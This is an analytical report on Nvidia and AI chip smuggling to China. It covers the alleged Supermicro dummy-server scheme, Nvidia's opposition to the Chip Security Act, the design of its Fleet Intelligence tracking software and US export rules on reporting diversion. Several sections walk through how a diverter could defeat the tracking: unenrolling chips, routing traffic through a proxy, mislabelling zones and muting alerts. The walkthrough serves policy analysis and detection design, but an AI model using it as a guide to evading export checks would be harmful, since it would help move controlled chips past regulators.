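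Prosecutors allege that the participants staged dummy servers where inspectors expected to find real ones, in order to pass inspections. For a company that relies on visits, this is worse than being refused access. When Megaspeed wouldn't let Nvidia's staff look inside its crates, the refusal was a warning, and by Teter's account Nvidia acted on it. Convincing dummies lead to a clean inspection report, which leaves the seller with proof that it checked and no reason to check again.

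Attestation would have made the trick much harder, because an empty case cannot sign a challenge. An inspector would still need to time the reply to check that the signature came from the machine in front of him and not from a real chip elsewhere.

Such an inspector would not have to test every machine. Suppose a tenth of the servers in a warehouse are dummies and the inspector picks machines at random. The chance that k picks are all genuine is about 0.9 to the power of k, which drops below 10 percent at 22 machines. If half are dummies, four picks are enough. But to have a 90 percent chance of catching 50 dummies among 17,544 chips, an inspector would have to test about 800. A few random tests can therefore expose the wholesale replacement of a shipment, but random testing is a poor way to find the kind of gap that Teter said might not have worried him. These figures also assume that the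 inspector chooses the machines, since a host who chose them could present only genuine ones, however many tests were run.

The allegations also suggest that a chipmaker could be misled about its indirect sales. Nvidia's estimates of these sales rely partly on information from the companies in between. If people inside a server maker conspire with the buyer, they can supply paperwork that matches the staged warehouse, and the chipmaker's records will look fine. Nvidia would then need evidence that does not pass through the server maker's sales staff, which could come from the chips themselves or from an unannounced visit.

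Teter called Supermicro a "great, great American OEM" (original equipment manufacturer) and said of the criminal case, "I don't know what that case has to do with Nvidia." He may be right about criminal liability, since the charges concern three individuals, but the case is relevant to detection because it involves Nvidia's chips and a sales channel that Nvidia uses. A chipmaker also has the least reason to complain about a customer like Supermicro. Nvidia could block a neocloud that had become a small customer without losing much revenue, but breaking with a major server maker would put sales to all of that company's lawful customers at risk.

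Supermicro also could not easily have reported the alleged scheme if the people who knew about it were taking part. A company relies on its employees to report violations, and a co-founder can discourage many of them from doing so. In such a case, a duty to report helps only if it also applies to someone outside the scheme who can see the evidence, such as an independent auditor or the chipmaker that supplied the chips.

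## Why Nvidia resisted mandatory tracking

Chips that report their own location would give a chipmaker evidence that a dishonest server maker could not alter. In May 2025, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification on exported AI chips and oblige license holders to tell BIS of credible signs of diversion. Nvidia did not endorse the bill, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Nvidia, AMD and Intel, opposed it. A chipmaker might resist such a rule because the rule would hurt lawful customers or because the company would rather not learn where its chips go, and its public arguments would be much the same either way.

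### From "no evidence" to an admission

Huang told Bloomberg News in Taipei in May 2025 that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." In the version that Fortune published, he argued mainly that Nvidia's newest systems, called Grace Blackwell, were hard to smuggle because they held as many as 72 AI chips and weighed nearly two tons each. He added that customers knew the rules and monitored themselves. Tom's Hardware's *There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion* (2025) reads the remark more charitably, as applying only to Grace Blackwell systems, though Huang said "any AI chip".

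A truck can easily carry two tons, and smugglers also had smaller hardware to move. Transformer cites a New York Times report that vendors at a market in Shenzhen were openly selling the H100, an older Nvidia chip. Earlier in May 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) noted that several news organizations had documented chips still flowing to China. Singaporean prosecutors had also charged three people with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips.

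According to the same Reuters article, Nvidia had publicly claimed that it could not track its products after selling them. If so, its lack of evidence was a poor guide to whether chips were being diverted, because it had few ways of collecting any. Also in May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. The request does not prove diversion, and Huang may not have known about it, but someone at Nvidia knew that the government was investigating.

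In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calling the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a technical feasibility review first. At the end of that month, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia's representatives to discuss US plans for location tracking and alleged security risks in the H20 (Bloomberg Government, *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says*, 2025).

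David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, published the company's answer, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in early August. He wrote that Nvidia's chips did not have, and should never have, back doors (hidden ways past a system's normal protections) or kill switches (which let an outsider disable a device remotely). He compared a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

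Reber did not discuss location verification. He came closest in a passage on "find my phone", where he wrote that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". His post thus left Nvidia free to offer its own location software, as long as customers could decline it. By December 2025 the company had such software and had been demonstrating it privately for months, according to *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard.

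Three months later, in March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". This doesn't strictly contradict what Nvidia had built, because the association speaks for many companies and a mandate would have to work on every exported chip, including those whose owners want to defeat it. But "untested" is hard to justify when engineers have run the technique on an H100. One draft amendment filed with the House Rules Committee also asks only for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" at the time, so it would presumably not require an infeasible method.

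Huang's tone had changed by mid-2026. When he landed in Taiwan for the Computex trade show, he urged Supermicro to tighten its export compliance (Techstrong IT, 2026). US prosecutors had brought their smuggling charges two months earlier, and Taiwanese prosecutors had just opened their own crackdown.

Teter nevertheless returned to the older defense in his House interview on December 2, comparing AI chips with Dell laptops and Toyota trucks. He was right that no chip reports its position unprompted. But James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documentation shows the processors already contain the necessary cryptographic key. Tracking them would now require only software and a network of servers. AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026) reports that Teter said in the same interview that customers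 had enrolled more than 100,000 chips in Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's tracking software. Nvidia has therefore already written a program for locating its chips, but it lets most customers decide whether to install it.

The next day, Huang admitted the smuggling to the Senate Banking Committee and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, had opened by accusing him of lying repeatedly to the public and to investors (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

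"It was not a lie," Huang replied when she challenged him on the earlier denials, according to Mollman. "It is my belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China." But his 2025 statement denied evidence of diversion by anyone, and a belief about one customer cannot support so broad a denial. He also told the senators that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough. That would make the 2025 statement careless rather than dishonest, but the public evidence is consistent with either.

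### What Foster says he heard

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia took a different position in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives had said they could technically meet the bill's requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) both summarize the interview.

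This account relies on the memory of Foster, who wants the bill to pass. He says the representatives "never put anything in writing", and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. His quoted words are also less specific than the summaries of them. He said that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Without a transcript, nobody outside the room can tell whether "this" meant a country-level location check, a working demonstration or everything in the bill.

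The engineering claim in Foster's account depends little on his memory, though. He worked as a particle physicist and designed chips before entering politics, so he probably understood the answer he was given. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes Nvidia in its publication *The Chip Security Act* as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and Nvidia later built it.

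Foster's account matters more for what it suggests about candor. If it is accurate, Nvidia's representatives told a legislator that the requirements were feasible while the company's trade association told Congress that they might not be. Companies often let an association say what they would rather not say themselves, though Nvidia may have had no hand in the wording. Even so, it could easily have corrected the impression. Foster said he did not ask why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily, though the answer would have been more revealing than the one about feasibility.

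### A location check is not a remote shutdown

The best argument against a mandate is that it could make American systems less secure. Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that the chips Nvidia exports are the same ones it sells to American hospitals, power companies and military agencies. If the government requires a tracking mechanism, anyone who finds a flaw in it could use that flaw to locate sensitive systems or to break in and disrupt them. Old chips may keep such a flaw for as long as they run.

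O'Grady and Reber both cite the Clipper Chip as a warning. The US National Security Agency introduced this encryption device in 1993 with built-in access for law enforcement, and officials repeatedly called it secure. The next year, a researcher at AT&T showed that the access feature had a serious design flaw, and only one commercial telephone used the chip.

The Clipper Chip, however, gave outsiders access to the content of people's calls, while ping-based verification only shows them the maximum distance the chip could be. The challenge and the signed reply don't reveal what the chip is computing or contain any command it must carry out.

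A remote shutdown needs such a command, or a license that lapses unless renewed. An attacker who took over every landmark server could record false locations and learn roughly where chips were, but the chips would keep working, whereas the keys to a shutdown system would let an attacker stop them all.

Some risk remains even without a shutdown command. Any program that answers outside messages can contain a bug that lets an attacker misuse it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the check would reuse attestation features Nvidia already markets to cloud companies, so most of what an attacker could target already exists. That answers part of the concern, but the timing software would still be new, and outside specialists should examine it before it becomes mandatory.

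The location data would be fairly coarse. The Action Fund gives a precision of about 50 miles (80 kilometers). Even that requires a reply within about 0.54 milliseconds, which is only possible with a landmark server nearby. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Reuters to expect country-level results. Data this coarse would be a problem for few commercial data centers, many of which advertise their locations. The risk is greater for secret facilities, but the draft bill concerns chips going to foreign countries, so an American military site would not need to run the check.

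Critics also fear what Congress might require later. The Senate version that O'Grady analyzed would require the Commerce and Defense departments to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and he notes that the think tanks RAND and the Center for a New American Security both proposed stronger on-chip controls in January 2024. The Action Fund answers that the bill, under its own terms, cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would limit a chip's functions based on its location. Both descriptions can be right, because a bill can order a study of such controls without mandating their use.

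But a later Congress can pass a different law, and Foster has said he would like it to. In 2025 he wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting, and in November 2026 he said he would introduce a bill requiring licenses to operate advanced chips. Nvidia therefore has reason to suspect that some supporters of location checks regard them as a first step toward such controls. It would be sensible for Nvidia to support the check and demand a firm ban on shutdowns. It could have done so in August 2025 on the basis of Reber's own distinction between user-controlled software and hardware back doors.

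### Foreign customers and foreign rivals

A technically harmless check can still frighten buyers. A bank in Kuala Lumpur may not care how ping-based verification works if its directors believe that an American agency is watching its computers. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* warns that the bill would raise doubts about the reliability of American AI technology, and recommends more money and staff for BIS instead. Even with more money and staff, BIS investigators would still need to know which chips to look for, and Fist complained to Reuters that they have no idea which ones to investigate once the chips are overseas.

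Supporters of the bill reply that chip operators already collect far more revealing data, including temperature and power use, and that the location data would go to companies and stay there. The Action Fund says the government would get no live feed. Companies would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The June 2026 text of the bill (House Rules Committee, 2026) also offers flexibility in countries with data privacy laws.

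This reply should reassure a customer who fears American surveillance, because it keeps the signal from the government. But it also makes enforcement harder, because a company with an interest in the sale decides what counts as credible evidence. The more a bill protects privacy this way, the more it depends on that company's honesty.

China's inquiry into the H20 shows that Nvidia's fear of losing customers had some basis. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, demanded documentation of an alleged back door in the chip. Nvidia denied that one existed. A reader commenting on Schneier's security blog post *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) asked how a shutdown command would reach a processor that sits inside a computer and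 doesn't handle networking itself. The same obstacle limits a location check, because the owner's machine must relay the challenge and the owner can block it. A missing response is suspicious, but it doesn't give anyone control of the chip.

Chinese officials made these accusations when no tracking mandate was in force, so rejecting the bill would not have protected Nvidia from them. The officials probably had other motives, since distrust of Nvidia helps Chinese chipmakers and tracking would threaten a supply of smuggled chips. But their inquiry, which came while Nvidia was trying to resume sales of the H20, gave the company a strong reason to deny publicly, in the broadest terms, that its chips contained anything of the kind.

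Reuters puts Nvidia's revenue from China in fiscal 2025 at $17 billion, or 13 percent of its total. The Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. Nvidia's lawful business there was thus worth two to three and a half times as much as the smuggled trade, and not all of the smuggling money went to Nvidia. A chipmaker that had no interest in smuggled sales could still have fought tracking to protect its lawful ones.

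Buyers outside China might not turn to another supplier if Nvidia's chips were tracked. Huawei is the alternative most often named, but Transformer judged in 2025 that it remained far behind American companies in quality and scale. The Action Fund adds that China cannot yet meet world demand, and that without verification, the government's other way to stop diversion is to block sales to whole regions. In that case, a customer in Malaysia may well prefer a chip with a location check to no chip.

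Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology made a similar case to Congress in June 2026, writing that the bill would make American chipmakers more competitive (Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*). Their endorsement warrants about as much skepticism as the chipmakers' opposition, because a mandate could bring the tracking companies business.

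### The cost of checking

Cost is the weakest objection. The firmware and the first year of servers would cost $13.5 million at the top of Avellar and Grunewald's range. Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue was $215.9 billion, or nearly $25 million an hour, so the company would take in that much in about 33 minutes. Losing one thousandth of its fiscal 2025 revenue from China would have cost it more, at $17 million. If Nvidia resisted for commercial reasons, it was worried about customers rather than engineering costs.

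O'Grady expects other drawbacks, including extra components, higher power consumption and slower processing. Those would apply to a mechanism that needs new hardware, but a software check that answers an occasional message should take very little of a chip's time. The complaint about the timetable is stronger, since the original bill allowed only 180 days and major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. But IAPS estimated that a software version could be ready in as little as six months, and the June 2026 text gave the Commerce Department a year just to write its final rule.

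The trade groups also pointed out that many data centers have no internet connection. The Action Fund answers that the bill would accept on-site audits or certifications at those sites. That makes compliance possible, but an audit is more expensive than a ping and easier to fool. Prosecutors say dummy servers were used to fool audits in the Supermicro case.

### Who else objects

One test of these arguments is whether a company whose chips were not being diverted would also make them. Such a company would certainly worry about new vulnerabilities. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy sells no chips and has opposed government back doors in other settings, including under the United Kingdom's Investigatory Powers Act, so it did not invent its objection for Nvidia's benefit. Shao (2026), writing in a New York University law journal, has no evident stake either. Shao criticizes the bill's ambiguous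 language and lack of enforcement mechanisms, and thinks it could fail in its aims while harming the American chip industry. But Shao proposes repairs to the bill and wants stronger enforcement, so is plainly not trying to keep diversion hidden.

A disinterested company with foreign buyers would also raise the fear of losing them. It would have less reason to say that the technology might not work at all when it already had a working version, or to ask for more study without offering to take part in a trial. The last two arguments are useful mainly for delay. The Action Fund complains that the trade groups wanted proof at global scale before any mandate while opposing the deployment that could provide it.

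The best evidence from outside Nvidia comes from Google. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters in 2025 that the company tracks the location of its own AI chips, and of others in its data centers, for security purposes. Google did not respond to a request for comment. If the sources are right, a company with a great deal to lose from hackers uses tracking as a security measure across a very large fleet.

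The example is limited because Google was tracking equipment in its own buildings. It had no foreign buyer to reassure, and its staff had no reason to falsify the results. Google's practice therefore weakens the claims that tracking is infeasible or inherently dangerous, but it is not evidence against the claim that customers will resent it.

AMD and Intel would make a better comparison because they sell AI chips to outside customers and have much smaller market shares than Nvidia. Apart from the association's statements, there is little public evidence of either company's views. If AMD objected as strongly as Nvidia even though far fewer of its chips were diverted, sales of diverted chips would seem a poor explanation for the resistance. If AMD supported tracking, that would suggest those sales do help explain it, though a smaller rival might also welcome a rule that embarrassed the market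 leader.

### What resistance says about reporting

A chipmaker's resistance to a tracking mandate is only weak evidence that it would hide diversion, because honest chipmakers also have reasons to resist. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a chipmaker that would report honestly has a 70 percent chance of opposing a tracking law, and one that would not has a 95 percent chance. An observer who initially thinks the two types are equally likely should, after seeing opposition, lower the chance that the chipmaker is honest from 50 percent to about 42 percent, or 0.70/(0.70 + 0.95).

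Nvidia's willingness to build optional tracking while resisting mandatory tracking is harder to interpret. It could be trying to keep its customers' trust, since customers who object to an optional tool can decline it. It could also want to choose what it learns. Under the bill, a worrying signal could trigger a duty to report, but if tracking is optional, Nvidia can avoid such signals by not pressing suspicious customers to install it.

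The company's statements about diversion are more directly relevant to how it might report. Someone reporting to BIS has to say that a fact is probably true before it is certain, and accept the disadvantages of saying so. In May 2025, Huang treated a lack of proof of diversion as a reason to be confident that it wasn't happening, although the company had few means of obtaining proof. An employee who reasoned the same way about a chip that had stopped sending its signal would file no report, without having to lie.

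Nvidia could have checked on its chips in China without waiting for a mandate, but Teter told the committees that he knew of no post-shipment checks there to confirm that licensed H200 chips were with their authorized users. Asked whether Nvidia had verified all the shipments, he said, "I don't think we have," according to AsiaOne. He added that Fleet Intelligence does not suit that older generation of chips well, but Nvidia could have asked to inspect them in person, which does not depend on software. Chinese customers or officials might have refused a visit, but a refusal would also have been worth knowing about.

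On November 30, 2026, the day before Huang's interview with the House committees, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Many of those customers are the foreign buyers whose trust a mandate was supposed to endanger. The security and commercial objections had not gone away since March, so pressure from Congress and investigators is the most likely reason for the change. The requirement is still Nvidia's own rule, so Nvidia can decide how strictly to apply it.

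## Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's own tracking software

Fleet Intelligence is a free monitoring service for companies that own or rent Nvidia's data center chips. The customer installs a small program, called the agent, on each server, and the agent sends readings from the server's chips to a service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia first offered Fleet Intelligence for a different purpose but now presents it as a tool against smuggling.

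### From maintenance to enforcement

In December 2025, Nvidia announced an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that would help data center operators spot overheating, wasted power and failing parts. The announcement did not mention smuggling. Reuters reported that the software could also indicate which country a chip was operating in, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* said Nvidia could not switch off a chip it found in China, but could probably use the data to work out how it got there.

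Nvidia still described the service as a way to monitor power, temperature, performance and health when it became generally available in May 2026. Nvidia had added a check that each chip was genuine and unaltered, but its launch post did not mention smuggling or location verification either.

On November 30, Nvidia described Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits" and said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the service. Three days later, Huang told senators that Nvidia had developed the service "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling".

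Nvidia may have had smuggling in mind from the start. Chinese regulators had accused it in 2025 of hiding a back door in the H20, so it had good reason to advertise the temperature graphs and say little about location. But software meant to detect smuggling has to work even when the customer is lying. Nvidia's manuals still mostly describe a maintenance tool, whose users can be assumed to be honest because they want it to work.

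### What the agent collects and where it goes

The agent runs directly on the server, or in a container on each server if the customer uses Kubernetes, a common system for managing software across many machines. It reads the chip's condition through Nvidia's driver and management software and also checks the rest of the server, according to Nvidia's *Architecture*. The readings for each chip include power, temperature, clock speed, utilization, memory and error codes (Nvidia, 2026). The agent changes nothing on the server, and Nvidia says it uses less than 1 percent of the main processor's time.

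By default, the agent sends health data every minute, takes an inventory every hour and runs attestation once a day, according to Nvidia's *Configuration*. Nvidia's *Helm Installation* shows that the data goes to an Nvidia server unless the customer enters another address. The customer views the data on a dashboard in Nvidia's cloud portal.

The service keeps data for 365 days unless the customer changes the period, according to Nvidia's *Settings*. A year is short for an export case. Commerce took about two years to blacklist Megaspeed, and in a case that long, the earliest records would be deleted before it ended unless someone had saved a copy.

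The customer can also stop the flow of data at any time. One command stops the agent, and another unenrolls it, deleting its credentials so that it sends Nvidia nothing more. Other settings turn off attestation and the inventory. A customer can also install the agent without enrolling it, or run it in an offline mode that writes to local files. These options make sense for maintenance, since some data centers have no internet connection and all machines are eventually retired. But they also let a customer comply with a rule to install the software without sending Nvidia any data.

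### What attestation proves

For attestation, the agent has the chip measure its firmware and configuration. The chip signs the measurements with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia, and the agent sends them to Nvidia's attestation service. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia created when it built the firmware, then returns a pass or a fail.

A pass shows that the chip is a real Nvidia product with unaltered firmware. It does not show where the chip is, who is using it or what it is computing, so a smuggled chip in Shenzhen would also pass.

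Fleet Intelligence can attest only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia's newer generations. Its agent also runs on the older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but cannot attest them. This may be what Teter meant when he told the House committees that the software did not suit the H200 well. Since ping-based verification works on an H100, the limit seems to come from Nvidia's service, not the hardware. The limit excludes some of the chips that matter most for enforcement, including the H200s now licensed for China.

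### How the service knows where a chip is

The dashboard groups servers by "compute zone". In an earlier version, customers created zones by data center, state or country and assigned machines to them, as Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes. Since version 1.4.2 of the service, the agent has supplied the zone, according to Nvidia's *Inventory*.

Whoever enrolls the agent supplies the zone, and can type any label into the enrollment command or leave it out, as Nvidia's *Usage* shows. The agent does not measure the zone itself. If the customer later re-enrolls the machine without giving a zone, the agent keeps the old one. A server enrolled as "kuala-lumpur-1" could therefore be moved to Shenzhen and still appear on the dashboard under that name.

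The country-level feature that Reuters reported must rely on something other than this label, but Nvidia's manuals do not specify what. It could use the internet address from which the data arrives, or the delay in a chip's replies, as in ping-based verification. The agent has an ordinary setting for sending its traffic through a proxy, or intermediate server, so if Nvidia relied on internet addresses, a chip in Shenzhen could appear to be in Malaysia by using a proxy there. A timing check would be harder to fool, because the detour through the proxy adds delay.

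Some of the parts for a timing check may already exist. On enrollment, the agent stores the address of a service that issues nonces (random numbers used once), presumably to stop customers from passing off an old signature as new. Nvidia could in principle measure how long a signed answer takes to come back. But its manuals do not describe landmark servers or any such timing, and the April 2026 list of the agent's code packages includes one for attestation but none for location.

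Nvidia's public documents also leave out how accurate its location estimates are, whether its employees see them, whether it compares the enrolled chips with its sales records, and what it does when a customer's agents stop reporting. Nvidia may have told BIS or its customers more in private, and it may add a stronger check before the new requirement takes effect. Until it publishes the method, outsiders have no basis for treating the location data as proof.

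### The November 2026 compliance program

The requirement for neoclouds was part of a broader program. Nvidia said it would continue its post-shipment checks, which can also cover chips still in their crates. It did not say how many sites it would visit or how it would choose them.

It also changed who answers to whom on compliance and security:

| Post or body | Reports to | Position on November 30, 2026 |
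|---|---|---|
| Chief compliance officer | Jensen Huang and the board | New post; Nvidia was considering outside candidates |
| Chief security officer | Jensen Huang | Existing post with a new direct line to him |
| Vice president of global intelligence | Jensen Huang | New post, leading a new national security team |
| National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee | The full board, as one of its committees | Already set up |

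The most useful of these changes is that the compliance officer now reports to the board. An officer with doubts about a customer whom the chief executive knows personally, as in the Megaspeed case, can now take them to the directors. The board has shown some willingness to confront Huang. Martin recounts that it reportedly forced him to resign in November, though it reinstated him 11 days later. But the officer will still work for Huang from day to day, and nobody in the table reports to anyone outside Nvidia.

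The new national security team will assess the risks of products, services and customers, and will deal with the intelligence agencies. Nvidia also promised to apply BIS's November 2026 remote access rules worldwide. These rules are meant to stop restricted buyers from evading the controls by renting chips abroad. According to Martin, they require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

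### How much of the fleet it covers

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. It gave no total for comparison, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. Suppose that only half of its $215.9 billion in fiscal 2026 revenue came from AI chips, which is probably too low, and that each chip brought in $45,000, about the reported import value of a GB300. Nvidia would then have sold about 2.4 million AI chips that year, and 100,000 would be about 4 percent of them. If all the revenue came from AI chips, the share would be about 2 percent. Including chips from other years would reduce it further. Even if "more than 100,000" meant 150,000, the share would be only about 6 percent, using the lower sales figure.

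The number of chips that Nvidia says the software covers also looks small next to the "hundreds of thousands" in its own cloud service, DGX Cloud, according to the May launch post. It is less than a quarter of the estimated number smuggled to China in 2024 and 2025, which is more than 450,000.

Those 100,000 chips are not a random sample, either. Their owners enrolled when the service was optional, and a company with something to hide would not have enrolled. Lambda, an American neocloud, was among the early users. There is no public count of how many of the chips are in countries with a high risk of diversion.

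The new requirement should raise the total, but it applies to only one kind of customer. It would cover a company like Megaspeed, but not American neoclouds, or foreign banks, universities and telephone companies that run their own chips. It also excludes distributors and server makers, though prosecutors say the alleged Supermicro scheme ran through a server maker. The small traders and university suppliers that Kondi found in trade and procurement records are not covered either. A smuggler could avoid the software by buying through a company that does not rent out chips.

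The announcement also does not define a non-US neocloud, so it is unclear how the rule would treat an American company's data center in Malaysia or a foreign company's American subsidiary. It sets no start date and does not specify whether neoclouds must enroll the chips they already have.

### The case for leaving it to Nvidia

Nvidia is well placed to run such a system because it designed the chips, wrote their firmware and holds the reference values for checking them. A government agency would need years to acquire the same knowledge, and would probably ask Nvidia for help.

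Nvidia also has access to customers that BIS lacks. A neocloud in Jakarta can ignore a letter from Washington more easily than one from its chip supplier. Nvidia can write the requirement into a sales contract and refuse further orders if the customer breaks it. For a company that depends on new chips, losing that supply may be a more immediate threat than a fine.

The service also gives honest customers a reason to keep it running. Lambda's chief scientist praised its alerts for catching failures and early warning signs. A customer that relies on the agent to find failing chips is less likely to switch it off than one that installed it only to satisfy a regulator. Buyers may also resent mandatory tracking less than its critics predicted. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would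 adopt the software if that helped its customers get approval for chips.

Nvidia can also move quickly. It announced the requirement without a new law, whereas Congress would have to pass the Chip Security Act and the Commerce Department would then have to write its rule. If chips are being smuggled now, a flawed system that is running this winter may catch more of the smuggling than a better one that starts in 2028.

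These are good reasons for Nvidia to build and install the software and collect the data, but much weaker reasons for Nvidia alone to interpret the data. Knowing how a chip's firmware works does not help an employee judge whether a customer's explanation is honest, and close ties with the customer may make that judgment harder.

### Five questions about credibility

How far outsiders can rely on a tracking system that the seller runs depends on five questions:

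- Is installation compulsory?
- Can the customer falsify the data?
- Can an outsider check the results?
- Must anyone report an alert?
- Would anyone learn of an alert that the seller ignored?

Nvidia is making installation compulsory for non-US neoclouds, but only under its own policy, which it can relax or waive for a valued customer. It has not said what it will do about a neocloud that refuses, or one that installs the agent and then turns it off. Requiring customers to keep every chip enrolled, and withholding new deliveries until they explain any gap, would be much stronger than only requiring them to install the software.

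Customers can falsify much of the data. They choose the zone label, so they can lie about where a Blackwell chip is. They also control the machine that runs the agent, which is open source, so a competent programmer could make a version that reports invented temperatures. Attestation checks the chip, and nothing in Nvidia's description suggests that it also checks the agent. But customers cannot easily invent a Blackwell chip that does not exist, because they cannot forge a chip's signature without the key inside it.

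Outsiders can check only part of the system. Anyone can read the agent's code and see what data leaves the machine, which should reassure customers who worry about spying, but outsiders can't see what Nvidia then does with the data on its own servers. Nvidia says customers can use the tool to verify their products for BIS audits. That wording suggests customers present the evidence when BIS asks and BIS has no direct access to the data, although Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, writes that the records feed those audits.

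Nvidia could let BIS see the data without building much. A customer's administrator can already invite another organization to see its fleet, according to Nvidia's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing*. The feature is meant to help cloud providers resolve their customers' faults, but it includes a "Viewer" role for other organizations, and Nvidia could require customers to invite BIS as a condition of sale. BIS would still see only the machines the customer had enrolled, under the labels the customer had chosen.

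Nvidia has made no public commitment to pass alerts to BIS. Huang told the senators that Nvidia was "firmly committed to sharing information" with the government, which leaves open what it will share and when. Under the published design, alerts go first to the customer. The customer decides which ones trigger an email or a message, and can mute a type of alert so that it disappears from the dashboard for the whole fleet. The manuals give hardware errors, low disk space and security problems as examples of alerts, but do not mention a chip in the wrong country.

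If Nvidia ignored an alert, probably nobody outside the company would find out. BIS would have no copy, and a customer that was diverting chips would be unlikely to complain. The new compliance officer could tell the board, but only after hearing of the alert from someone else. Outsiders might still discover the diversion through other evidence, such as trade records, but that evidence would not show that Nvidia had received a warning. Sending a copy of the same signals to an independent operator would create an outside record of the warning.

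### Following one alert

Take a hypothetical neocloud in Malaysia that buys 1,000 Blackwell chips through a server maker and secretly sends 48 of them to Shenzhen. Nvidia requires it to use Fleet Intelligence. The warning could be lost at any of six points:

1. The neocloud never enrolls the 48 chips. Nvidia can notice only by comparing the 952 chips that report with the number delivered, and in Megaspeed's case its count of chips bought through partners was 50,000 short.
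2. The neocloud enrolls all 1,000 chips, then unenrolls 48 before moving them. To Nvidia, this looks the same as retiring six old eight-chip servers.
3. The neocloud leaves the agents running in Shenzhen and sends their traffic through a proxy in Malaysia. The chips pass attestation every day under their old zone label. Whether Nvidia notices depends on the location method that it has not published.
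4. The service detects the mismatch but shows it only on the customer's dashboard, and the neocloud mutes the alert.
5. An Nvidia employee sees the alert and asks about it. The neocloud answers that its engineers were testing a private network, and the employee closes the case.
6. The employee does not believe the answer and tells the compliance department. It puts the neocloud on the no-sell list but does not tell BIS.

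If the warning had an 80 percent chance of getting past each of the six points, the chance that BIS would hear of it would be 0.8 to the power of 6, or about 26 percent. The 80 percent figure is invented, and it is too high for a deliberate smuggler, who would not enroll the chips, or would unenroll them, leaving the service with no location to check.

Nvidia's best defense is therefore to raise an alert when chips stop reporting. At the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a fleet of 1,000 chips would lose only four or five a year to faults. If 48 stop reporting in the same week, a network failure or maintenance might explain it, but the neocloud should be able to show an inspector the machines. Nvidia could do this without a new way of measuring location. It would need the serial number of every chip delivered to the neocloud, including those sold through server makers, and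 someone to compare that list with the chips that pass attestation each day.

Even if Nvidia detected every such silence, someone at the company would still have to see the alert, doubt the customer's explanation and decide to tell BIS. If each step had an 80 percent chance of happening, about half of the warnings would reach BIS. A legal duty to report would improve those odds, but only for alerts that an employee had already taken seriously.

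## What US export law now requires of a seller that learns of diversion

The EAR contain no general duty to tell BIS that someone else has diverted a chip. Under BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, the part of the regulations that defines violations, a person who learns of a violation "may notify" the bureau's enforcement office, and a further paragraph confirms that not doing so is not an offense. But once a seller discovers diversion, other rules limit what it may do with the diverted goods and sometimes require it to correct what it has told the government.

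### What counts as knowing

Most of these rules depend on what the seller knows. BIS defines knowledge as either "positive knowledge" that something is so or is substantially certain to happen, or "an awareness of a high probability" of it. BIS can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts. The wording dates from 1996 and matches the standard in US foreign bribery law, according to Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog. In bribery law, the standard covers companies that pay bribes through agents and avoid asking what the agents do, and a chipmaker that sells through resellers is in a similar position.

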